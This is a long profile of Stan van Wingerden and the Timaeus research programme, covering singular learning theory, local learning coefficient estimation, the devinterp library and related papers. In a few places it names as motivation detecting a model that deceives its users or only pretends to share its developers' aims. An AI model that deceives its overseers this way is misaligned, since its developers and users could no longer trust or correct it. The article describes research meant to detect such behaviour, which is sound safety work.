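# Stan van Wingerden's career and work in AI safety

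## From physics and trading to the founding of Timaeus, to October 2023

Stan van Wingerden trained as a physicist and was chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm before co-founding Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, in October 2023. At Timaeus, van Wingerden first worked in operations and finances. In June 2026, van Wingerden joined the founding team of a larger nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Its launch post lists seven people on that team. Both organizations work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

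The facts about van Wingerden's earlier career come from a single line of biography in *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), which lists an MSc in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and a past job at a trading firm. The post does not name the firm, give dates for the degree or the job, or mention a thesis. Since van Wingerden signed the post, the line is close to first-hand. Jesse Hoogland, who became executive director, holds the same degree from the same university, but the post does not explain how the two came to work together.

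By late 2022 van Wingerden was writing publicly about finance. On 8 November, *FTX Crisis* (Young, NunoSempere and colleagues, 2022) set out what people then knew about the run on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and van Wingerden was one of its four signatories. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, van Wingerden expressed surprise that nobody had hedged an exposure to cryptocurrency, and gave practical reasons why a hedge might have failed, such as its cost or the risk that the other party would default. These remarks fit a trading background, but they do not explain the move into AI safety, and any reason offered for it would be a guess.

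### The theory and the research programme

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its data. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, and it is hard to tell from the parameters what the network computes. Many alignment proposals depend on working this out, for instance to find out whether a model is deceiving its users.

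Timaeus set out to approach this through singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed over some 25 years. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings, called the posterior, and updates it as data come in. In textbook models, every setting gives a different function, and the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the best setting as data accumulate. In neural networks, however, many settings give the same function. A simple example is the model y = abx, where only the product of the parameters a and b matters. If the true function is y = 0, the best settings form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, and no bell curve fits that shape. The point where the lines cross, at the origin, is called a singularity.

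The geometry of such points largely controls how these models learn, according to the University of Amsterdam's workshop page *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023). The learning coefficient, a number computed from that geometry, acts as an effective dimension of the model. It helps explain why networks with enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly can still do well on new data.

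SLT also predicts phase transitions, which are sudden changes during learning in the kind of solution a network has found. The founders of Timaeus built their programme on these transitions, which result from a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. To a first approximation, each region of parameter settings has a "free energy".

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of data points, L the loss of the best setting in the region and λ its learning coefficient. The posterior gathers where F is lowest. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 10 (invented numbers). With 1,000 data points the simple solution scores about 135 and the complex one about 159, so the simple one wins. With 10,000 the scores are about 1,046 and 992, and the posterior has moved to the complex one. The first term grows faster than the second, so a small gain in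 accuracy eventually pays for the added complexity.

Developmental interpretability applies this picture to real training runs. Mechanistic interpretability, which is better known, usually searches a finished network for circuits, groups of parameters that carry out a recognizable computation. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying how such structure forms during training, one phase transition at a time, much as biologists study an embryo to understand an animal. Van Wingerden was one of its four co-authors, along with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne. They hoped the method would at least show evaluators when and where in a network to look, and at best let developers stop a training run when a dangerous capability began to form.

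The four signatories pointed out a gap in their own argument. SLT describes a posterior that shifts as data accumulate, but training follows a single path through the parameters, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes small corrections from small batches of data. A single training run is rather like a single particle, which in physics has no phase transitions. The signatories nevertheless conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions in the sense of SLT, because the shape of the loss governs both. They had verified the connection in detail only for one very small network, a toy model of superposition, built to show how a network packs more features into its parameters than it has room to store separately.

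### The meetings of 2023

The outline of July 2023 grew out of a meeting in Berkeley. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced that it would run from 19 June to 1 July, with a first week of tutorials, live-streamed from the Topos Institute, and a second week of research talks. Lin wrote that understanding how an AI system builds up its knowledge would not solve alignment on its own, but that real progress would probably need breakthroughs in that area. The call for participants, *Singularities against the singularity*, listed the speakers as Murfet, Susan Wei, Lin, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland "and others", without naming van Wingerden.

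Van Wingerden seems to have helped organize the summit. In a grant proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, a core team of Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden wrote that "we" had run it, with roughly 140 people online and 40 in person, but they did not say who did what. They credited Murfet with first proposing developmental interpretability, and Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first bringing SLT to the attention of people in alignment. They credited van Wingerden with no separate intellectual contribution, so the proposal gives no evidence that he helped originate the agenda.

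The proposal requested funding for six months of work to test whether the agenda was viable. The team would look for phase transitions during the training of networks with some known structure, and compare what formed at each transition with the circuits in the finished network. They also planned to assess confidentially whether the research might help others build more capable AI.

The second meeting of that year, an informal workshop that the Timaeus announcement calls a retreat, took place in Amsterdam from 18 to 21 September. The University of Amsterdam programme scheduled theory for Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, Zach Furman was to present a new paper on estimating the learning coefficient, and van Wingerden was to follow with an hour on computing the estimate in practice and on its applications. Van Wingerden's first publications on SLT would also be on the practical side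 of the subject. A hackathon in Melbourne followed in October.

### The launch and the question of founders

Planning for Timaeus had begun in June, the month of the Berkeley summit, and van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel announced it on 22 October 2023. Its aim was "fundamental breakthroughs in technical AI alignment" through mathematics and the sciences. Its work consisted of research on SLT and developmental interpretability, training for new researchers, and outreach to academics. People worked remotely and met at workshops. Van Wingerden and colleagues also wrote that their work might speed up AI capabilities and that they were taking advice on this. When a reader asked whether Timaeus would publish everything by default, a reply in the comments said it would decide project by project.

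Timaeus had a modest grant of $142,000 through Manifund, led primarily by Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger already knew the team, as one of Timaeus's two advisers and Hoogland's former supervisor in a training programme. Ashgro acted as fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering the funds. The founders said they could use another $500,000 at once and, if the research went well, would try to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024. Van Wingerden, whose title was "Operations & Finances", therefore managed a budget that covered about six months' work, and Timaeus would soon need more. By February 2024 the team was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and had funds until October.

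Two versions of Timaeus's announcement differ on who counts as a founder. The Effective Altruism Forum version lists a core team of four, with Murfet as research director. The LessWrong version lists only Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel, who was in charge of strategy and outreach, and separately credits Murfet with establishing the research agenda. The LessWrong version appears to be the later revision, because it lists a collaborator, Jake Mendel, as working at Apollo Research, while the Forum version lists Mendel as an independent researcher. Timaeus's retrospective on 2024 again refers to "a team of four" and gives the first budget as $145,000.

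Van Wingerden is in the core team on both lists and is named first in the forum byline. This is good reason to call van Wingerden a co-founder, the term used for Hoogland in *Jesse Hoogland*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The three signatories are founders by any definition. Murfet supplied the scientific agenda and was on the team that sought the first grant, but kept a university post. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

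### How common are phase transitions?

In the October announcement, the founders wrote that they considered the strongest criticism of their programme to be that, although phase transitions do occur in the training of neural networks, nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment. They said that finding out was one of their top priorities and that they would start with small systems. Hoogland and colleagues had already raised this worry in July, when they listed four ways the agenda could fail. Most of the important structure might form gradually rather than in transitions. Transitions might also be too frequent to sort, so large that each involved most of the network, or too isolated from one another to add up to a picture of the whole.

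A commenter on LessWrong raised the more basic question of whether anyone had shown that phase transitions exist outside toy models. Many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, which are flat, then steep, then flat again. But a curve can take that shape without a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because several components must improve together before any of them is much use.

A co-author of a 2023 paper on the toy model of superposition (van Wingerden was not an author) replied by separating two meanings of the term. In a dynamical transition, one critical point of the loss dominates the training path for a while and then another does, which often produces a step in the loss curve. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior jumps from one region to another as data accumulate. Under SLT, if training moves from one solution to another with lower loss and a higher learning coefficient,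 as in the numerical example above, then a Bayesian transition underlies the move, given enough data. Proving that this condition holds for large networks would be hard, but researchers can test it by estimating both coefficients and comparing them. The co-author conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy models, but thought it reasonable to be confident that they exist.

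This answers the commenter's question better than it answers the founders' own objection, because showing that transitions exist does not show that they are common. A reply further down the same thread said it was too early to know how many occur in training a large language model. According to the reply, big transitions would be easy to find, but small ones would need more computing power and better tools, and the agenda could fail if all the transitions that mattered for alignment were small.

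In February 2024, four months after the launch, *Timaeus's First Four Months* described experiments on two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One was a language model with 3 million parameters, and the other was a network with 50,000 parameters trained on linear regression. The researchers tracked the local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's complexity, during training and found "hidden" transitions. This was some evidence that learning happens in discrete stages. The stages were not always fast when measured in training steps, so the team began to call them "developmental stages". They expected enough of the important structure to form this way to make the approach viable, though still not all structure.

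The result is real but narrower than the July outline had promised. The programme's own proponents produced it, using networks that were small even for the time; Timaeus hoped to reach GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by the end of the year. The change of name also weakens one argument for the programme. Commenting on the July outline, the LessWrong user johnswentworth had made a stronger case for phase transitions than its signatories did, arguing that a network changes slowly between transitions and observers can see where it is heading, so the sudden changes are the ones safety researchers must catch. That argument gives less reason to watch a stage that unfolds over many training steps, though such a stage may still be worth detecting.

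Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the outline, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. Kosoy thought it was more important to explain generalization, or why a trained network behaves as it does on inputs outside its training data. In Kosoy's view, SLT might explain this, "phase transitions or no", once someone had closed the gap between ideal Bayesian learning and SGD.

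## Explaining and measuring model complexity, from October 2023

In October 2023, the month Timaeus launched, Hoogland and van Wingerden published a long post, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. It explains a method that Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei had introduced earlier that year, in a paper whose expanded version is *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). Hoogland and van Wingerden contributed an explanation for people in alignment and a Python library, devinterp, for trying the method. They signed the post jointly, so its argument is evidence of a shared view rather than of van Wingerden's own.

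### Why weights, behaviour and flatness mislead

The post starts from the problem of telling whether two networks that behave alike on every test an evaluator runs will also behave alike on other inputs, or whether one is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Comparing their weights (parameters) does not settle this, because many settings of the weights give the same function and very similar settings can give different functions. Comparing behaviour does not settle it either, because networks that compute different functions can have the same loss, and checking them input by input would take an astronomical number of inputs. Some of those inputs might also trigger the behaviour the evaluator fears.

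Hoogland and van Wingerden therefore borrowed an idea from mathematics and looked for an invariant, a number that stays the same however one writes the network down. Two networks with different values differ in kind, but matching values are inconclusive. The invariant is only modestly useful for their original problem, because a difference in one number would not show which network was deceptive.

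Their candidate measure is based on how much room there is around a solution. If many nearby settings do almost as well as the trained one, it takes little information to pick out a good setting, and in that sense the solution is simple. Researchers often measure this room by flatness. They approximate the bottom of the loss surface as a smooth bowl, using the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and compute the bowl's volume. This works if the surface curves upward in every direction. In neural networks, many directions, often most of them, have no curvature, so the formula gives an infinite volume. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the zeros, which makes the volume finite but very large. Hoogland and van Wingerden objected that a bowl is the wrong shape here. Where the second-order terms vanish, higher-order terms determine how much room there is.

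### The local learning coefficient

Instead of asking how large the volume is, the post asks how fast it shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε approaches zero, Watanabe's theory gives

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number known as the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. A larger λ means that good settings run out faster as the standard rises, so the solution is more complex.

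Three losses with two parameters, x and y, show what the Hessian misses.

| Loss | Hessian at the origin | λ | When ε falls 10,000-fold, the volume shrinks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | curved in both directions | 1 | 10,000 times |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | zero | 1/2 | 100 times |
| x²y⁴ | zero | 1/4 | 10 times |

For x² + y², the good settings fill a disc of area πε. For x⁴ + y⁴, each parameter can range up to about ε^(1/4) from zero, so the area scales as ε^(1/2). The loss x²y⁴ is zero along both axes, so the good settings form a cross. Most of its area is in the wider arm, which runs along the x-axis and has a width of about ε^(1/4). The last two losses have the same Hessian at the origin, but their areas scale differently. According to a footnote in the post, the Hessian's rank, the number of independent curved directions, is still useful as a lower bound on the complexity. (The footnote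 originally called it an upper bound.) The rank is zero for the last two losses, so the bound is uninformative there.

In an ordinary model, where the surface curves in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. Twice λ is therefore the effective dimension, which is 2, 1 and 1/2 for the three losses. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Their paper reproduces, with permission, the post's picture of the first and third losses.

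The logarithm matters for the model y = abx, whose loss near the zero function is proportional to a²b², so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. As ε shrinks, its power eventually dominates the logarithm, but slowly. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is exactly a²b², cutting ε from one ten-thousandth to one hundred-millionth shrinks the volume by a factor of about 55, whereas ε^(1/2) alone would shrink it by a factor of 100.

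### Estimating it in a real network

The estimator slightly disturbs the trained network many times and records how much the loss rises, because nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions.

It begins at the trained weights. At each step a sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes a small batch of data, moves the weights a little downhill, and adds random noise. A further term pulls the weights back towards their starting point, so that the sampler explores only the neighbourhood. After discarding the early steps, the researcher averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at the trained weights, and multiplies by n/log n:

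estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average sampled loss − loss at the trained weights).

With n = 10,000 data points, n/log n is about 1,086. If the sampled loss averages 0.02 above the loss at the trained weights, the estimate is about 22.

This works because the noise acts like a temperature T in physics, here equal to log n / n. The probability that the sampler visits a setting falls exponentially as the setting's loss rises relative to T. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λT, so dividing by T gives λ. In a plain bowl, every direction contributes T/2 to this average, just as every such direction of motion contributes T/2 to the energy of a warm object. Flatter directions contribute less. Watanabe proved in 2013 that, under the theory's technical conditions, an estimate at this temperature is right on average as n grows.

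SGLD is practical for large networks because each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, whereas older samplers need the whole dataset at every step. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues ran eight independent chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. Covering a whole training run took about an hour on one TPU, a chip made for machine learning. They picked the settings from a sweep and judged by eye how many early steps to discard. They also treated the multiplier as a setting to tune, using 30 instead of the n/log n that the theory specifies.

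Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. These are the most realistic models for which mathematicians know the true coefficient. The estimates tracked the known values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. In a second experiment, they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, but their LLCs still differed, and runs with a lower LLC did better on test images. There is no known true value to check these estimates against, and Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between models in the same context.

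### The devinterp library

The post invites readers to install devinterp and call a single function, and describes the process as easy "up until that point". The user supplies a trained model and its data, and the library runs the chains, records the losses and returns the average estimate and the spread between chains. Example notebooks help the user check that the chains are healthy and choose settings.

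The project page for version 0.2.0 of *DevInterp* lists the main contributors as Hoogland, van Wingerden and Wang, in that order. The page includes a warning that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science" and will take "some time and pain" to get working. That version worked with transformers only if the user wrapped the model in a few extra lines of code. By version 1.2.0, which Snyk's *devinterp* (2024) dates to 20 September 2024, the credits and suggested citation for *DevInterp* (2024) listed van Wingerden first, followed by Hoogland, George Wang and William Zhou. The warning remained in that version, and version 1.3.2, the last 1.x release, has the same warning, contributor order and suggested citation.

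The release notes for versions 1.0.0 to 1.3.2, as Safety's *Devinterp* reproduces them, list 13 merged contributions, including four from the account svwingerden. One added a first version of "RLLC", apparently the refined LLC, which measures the complexity of part of a network, or of the network on one kind of data. Another brought over changes from Timaeus's internal code, a third corrected how the chains set their random seeds, and the last was a quick fix to the sampler's metrics. One other account, wz-ml, also had four, while Hoogland and Wang had two each. The counts are a crude measure because contributions vary greatly in size, and the code from inside Timaeus may have had several authors. Still, the notes show that van Wingerden helped write and maintain the software, which a job title in operations would not suggest.

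The audience was small. Two months after version 1.2.0, Snyk counted 75 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and eight contributors.

The latest release, 2.0.0, came out in 2026 with a rewritten interface. *DevInterp* is now mainly a tool for language models, and its example script runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. Besides the LLC, it computes susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the network responds to a small change in the data, and Bayesian influence functions, which measure how the losses on different examples move together. A plainer notice that all sampling is sensitive to its settings, with a link to a guide, has replaced the line about art and science. William Snell is now listed first of ten authors and van Wingerden last. According to the project page, most of the code is a port of joint work done inside Timaeus, so the order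 is weak evidence of who devised what.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Hoogland and van Wingerden acknowledged that the estimate depends on the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of samples, although the true coefficient does not. They told readers to expect "weirdly high", infinite and negative values. A negative complexity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate turns negative when the sampler reaches settings with a lower loss than the trained weights. In the example above, a gap of −0.005 would give about −5. The theory also assumes that the network sits at a minimum, which a network in the middle of training generally does not. For these reasons they cared less about the exact value than about ranking networks correctly, so that a more complex network should get a higher estimate.

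Later work supports the warning about settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), researchers varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model, and the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the pull's strength. They consider this consistent with the theory, since a looser pull lets the sampler reach more of the space, but it means that an LLC value is uninformative without the settings. The experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed tuning to keep the sampler numerically stable, with final step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003.

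Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a stricter test of five samplers by generating weights whose exact coefficient they could calculate. The earlier check on deep linear networks had compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient possible for the task, which is only a lower bound for any particular setting of the weights. Plain SGLD could be accurate on average, but many runs broke down numerically at the step sizes where it was accurate. A variant called RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly. It still overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate settings.

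The more worrying result came from a small language model, where no true value is available. When the step size was too large, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning, whereas the RMSProp version returned no number. The 2023 post had recommended plain SGLD as a starting point. Users of devinterp can avoid it because version 1.3.0 added a more general sampler with an RMSProp option. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found the RMSProp version better than plain SGLD, and used deep linear networks to narrow down the settings before measuring anything else. This is sensible calibration, although settings that suit a linear network may not suit a transformer.

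Proofs that SGLD converges usually assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks break such limits, and they call the sampler's local success an open theoretical problem. In November 2026, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* still described a trial-and-error search for settings, for a related measurement, and left the robustness of that search to future work.

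It is also unclear how useful a reliable estimate would be. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that the LLC changes at points in training where identifiable structure forms. But they describe the evidence as "largely retrospective", because researchers find a transition and match it to a known event after training has ended. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. This is the most important gap, because the programme was meant to warn developers during training.

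### Skalse's objection: does SLT explain generalization?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2023. Skalse did not dispute the mathematics, but argued that "complexity" in SLT is not the kind that matters for predicting how a network behaves on new data, and that posts by Hoogland and by Liam Carroll, another writer on SLT, had given readers the opposite impression. The 2023 explainer is open to the same objection because it states that neural networks are "intrinsically biased towards simpler solutions".

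Skalse made the point with a polynomial model, and a simpler invented one illustrates it. Suppose the only observation is that y = 1 when x = 1. The constant y = 1 and the curve y = x² both fit it. The model y = θ⁹ + (1 − θ⁹)x², with one parameter θ between −1 and 1, fits the observation for every value of θ. But θ⁹ is close to zero over most of the range, so about 77% of the values give something close to the curve, and fewer than 1% give something close to the constant. A Bayesian learner that starts with no preference among values of θ will therefore favour the curve, although most people would call the constant simpler. Swapping the two functions in the formula reverses the preference. In both cases the learner favours the function that more values of θ approximate, but which function that is depends on how the formula turns parameters into functions. In Skalse's view, that mapping is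 what needs to be studied, and SLT explains little about it.

A defender of SLT replied by dividing the puzzle in two. One part is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all. SLT comes close to answering that, the defender argued, subject to open questions such as how far ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning. The other part is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, and the defender conceded that SLT is far from an answer. What it does offer is a reduction. For a Bayesian learner, the error on new data is roughly

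L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the best achievable loss and ν is a second quantity from Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of all three.

Skalse accepted that this reduction was relevant and not trivial, but found the first part of the puzzle not very mysterious and thought it better to approach the second by studying the map from parameters to functions. Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expected the learning coefficient to correlate with ordinary notions of simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed with both points, writing that a low λ almost certainly does correlate with simplicity in neural networks, but that the mathematics of SLT does not establish this. Skalse added that any specific claim about what networks tend to learn needs further assumptions.

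The two sides ended up close together on the substance, and Skalse's main point stood. Evidence for a link between a low LLC and good generalization has to come from experiments, such as the one on ResNet18. That experiment is encouraging, but it covers one architecture on one set of images, and changing the learning rate could affect both the LLC and test accuracy without one causing the other. The defender also granted that the messaging had been at fault, having met people at the Berkeley summit who believed SLT had solved the second part of the puzzle. The defender wrote that SLT's value for now lay in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there.

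## Operations, engineering and research papers at Timaeus, 2024 to early 2026

In early 2025 van Wingerden was still in charge of operations and finances, now with the title of director. Timaeus used that title in a hiring notice for a research lead, two research scientists and a research engineer, with a deadline of 13 February. By September van Wingerden was Director of Engineering. In a notice for a research engineer to start in October or November, with a deadline of 14 September, Timaeus named van Wingerden as the new engineer's manager. Neither notice includes a reason for the change of role.

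The engineer's duties suggest what van Wingerden now oversaw: building and maintaining research infrastructure, turning theoretical ideas into working tools, and scaling experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. The February notice had listed the same duties and mentioned weekly meetings of an engineering team, so the work predates the title. Van Wingerden's involvement does too, since the devinterp credits already listed van Wingerden first in September 2024. Hoogland and van Wingerden held the screening calls in both hiring rounds.

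The operations job had also grown. In a later Manifund request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for money to extend its funding from six months to about a year. By its review of 2024, Timaeus had doubled from four people to eight, expected to grow to up to 12, and had around $2.5 million for 2025. Adjusted for the shorter period the first budget covered, that is almost a ninefold increase over that budget.

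In the same review, Timaeus reported that it had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Sampling takes more memory than training, but splitting the data and the model across several chips kept this manageable. A few hundred samples, spread over a handful of chains, often gave consistent measurements, although the team had worried that larger models would need far more. Consistent measurements can still be inaccurate, because chains with the same settings can give the same wrong value.

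### Measuring single attention heads

Van Wingerden co-authored at least three research papers between October 2024 and January 2026. He shared first authorship of the earliest with George Wang and Hoogland, and the machine learning conference ICLR selected it as a Spotlight paper for 2025.

An ordinary LLC is one number for a whole network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted it to measure single components and specific kinds of data. To measure a single component, they froze all the other weights and let the sampler vary only that component. The estimate then reflects how precisely the component's weights must be set for the network to keep its performance. To measure how much of that precision concerns one kind of data, such as computer code, they computed the loss on that data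 alone. The rest of the method is the same as for the whole network.

They applied it to the 3-million-parameter language model from Timaeus's first experiments. The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. Some heads, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. Others, which Wang and colleagues call multigram heads, mostly store common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps.

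The 16 heads had similar curves early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorized more sequences, while heads with lower values did something simple, such as induction or matching brackets. This fits the reading of the LLC as a description length. The grouping involved some judgement, since they chose the number of groups by eye and the usual measures of cluster quality did not work with only eight curves per layer. Groups fitted to the original run mostly carried over to three further training runs, though a few heads landed in the wrong group.

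The induction heads provided a better test, because a separate method confirmed what the refined LLC suggested about them. The network's two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They checked by ablation, replacing a head's output with its average and finding which of the network's predictions worsened most. For this head, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters.

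It also helped them find a circuit that nobody had described before. Partway through training, multigram heads in the first layer lost some of the simple sequences they had stored and began to supply information to the second layer. One second-layer head matches brackets. When the researchers cut off its input from the first-layer multigram heads, its predictions got worse for nested brackets, but by the end of training this had little effect on unnested ones.

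Ablation takes less compute, however, and one version of it ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC. Wang and colleagues answered that ablation has less theory behind it, which is why so many versions exist, and that some heads stood out more clearly in the refined LLC. They treat the methods as complementary. On a network this small, the main argument for the refined LLC is its curves over training.

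The note on equal contribution does not list who did what. At least part of van Wingerden's share was probably software, because the experiments used devinterp, and a first version of "RLLC" had been added to it from van Wingerden's account.

### Compression as a check on complexity

No true LLC is known for large transformers, but a project on compression offered an indirect check on the estimates. Timaeus began the project with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to study how far someone could compress a model's weights and what that would mean for attempts to steal them. Timaeus had planned to finish the initial work by April 2025. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in October, with van Wingerden as the fourth of five authors.

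They start from the principle of minimum description length (MDL), by which the best model lets a sender describe the data most briefly. The sender first transmits the model, then the data encoded using it. A more exact model shortens the second part but lengthens the first. In the classical theory, the message for a model with d parameters and n data points is about (d/2) log n longer than with a code built on the true distribution. That result does not hold for the models SLT covers, such as neural networks. In their 2023 explainer, Hoogland and van Wingerden had called the extension to such models an open problem.

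The new proof extends it with a particular code. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of candidate models, spaced so that every possible model lies within a distance ε of one on the list. Candidates that take up more of the parameter space get shorter codewords. If V(ε) is the share of the space around a candidate, its codeword has a length of about log(1/V(ε)). The best spacing is about 1/n. A finer list makes distinctions that n data points cannot support, and a coarser one adds more to the data part of the message than it saves on the model. Putting ε = 1/n into Watanabe's volume formula gives

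extra length ≈ λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

so the learning coefficient λ takes the place of d/2. In the model y = abx, with zero as the true function, d/2 is 1 and λ is 1/2. With a million data points, the leading term falls from about 20 bits to about 10.

The theorem assumes independent data points and a true distribution that the model can represent exactly. It also concerns an idealized code that nobody would use on a real network. The link to practical compression is a looser argument about quantization, which rounds every parameter to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. Rounding divides the parameter space into cells of width h and volume h^d. A cell should fit inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives

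bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A cell can have the right volume and still stick out of the region, so this is a heuristic.

Urdshals and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same order, with copies saved at many points in training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They rounded each copy more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of rounding values at that point with the estimated LLC. Copies with a higher LLC needed more values. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear, with R² at or above 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). The relationship was less clear for other forms of compression.

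| Method | What it does | How compressibility tracked the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, tuned range | rounds parameters within a range chosen to keep the loss low | straight line over selected checkpoints |
| Quantization, full range | rounds within a range set by the largest parameter | same direction, poorer straight-line fits |
| Factorization | replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones | mostly as predicted, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
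| Noise in proportion to each parameter | disturbs large parameters more | mostly as predicted |
| Noise of a fixed size | disturbs all parameters equally | no simple relation |
| Pruning | removes random attention heads, then retrains for 1,000 steps | curves too rugged to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues suggest reasons for some of the failures. For example, the size of the parameters changes during training, which probably distorts the fixed-noise test.

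The linear fits are weaker evidence than their R² values imply, partly because they leave out checkpoints outside the linear range. More importantly, both the LLC and the number of rounding values tend to rise during training, so many other quantities that grow during training would also correlate with compressibility. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves looked much the same. Comparing networks with the same size and training length but different LLCs would be a stronger test.

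The absolute values of the estimates are also a problem. For Pythia they are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list this among the "unrealistic values" that the method produces. With λ = 500 and 6.9 billion parameters, the formula above would allow less than a millionth of a bit per parameter, whereas rounding each parameter separately takes at least one bit. The experiments therefore support the direction of the relation but provide little evidence of its size. They also do not yet answer the security question, for which the paper provides only groundwork. Timaeus had earlier written of eliminating its main concerns, but van Wingerden and the four co-authors now wrote that "significant methodological challenges remain" for LLC estimation.

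This paper states what each author did, unlike the one on attention heads. Van Wingerden ran the first sweeps to find workable sampler settings, helped with the implementation and managed the experimental infrastructure. Einar Urdshals led the experiments, Edmund Lau of AISI developed the theory, and Murfet led the project. Van Wingerden had a supporting role, but the results depended on his work because the estimates are so sensitive to the sampler settings. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip.

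### Sorting a model's responses

In January 2026 van Wingerden was the fifth of six authors of a study that used the same kind of sampling to map the patterns a language model has learned. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, took their name for the method from physics, where researchers infer the structure of a material from its response to light. Their probe is a small change in the training data that gives more weight to one token in one context, and each attention head's response is its susceptibility:

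χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss. The covariance shows whether φ and ℓ − L move together as the sampler disturbs the network. A strongly negative χ means harmful changes to the head hurt this prediction more than most. Each token in context gets one value per head, and tokens with similar lists of values probably rely on the network in similar ways.

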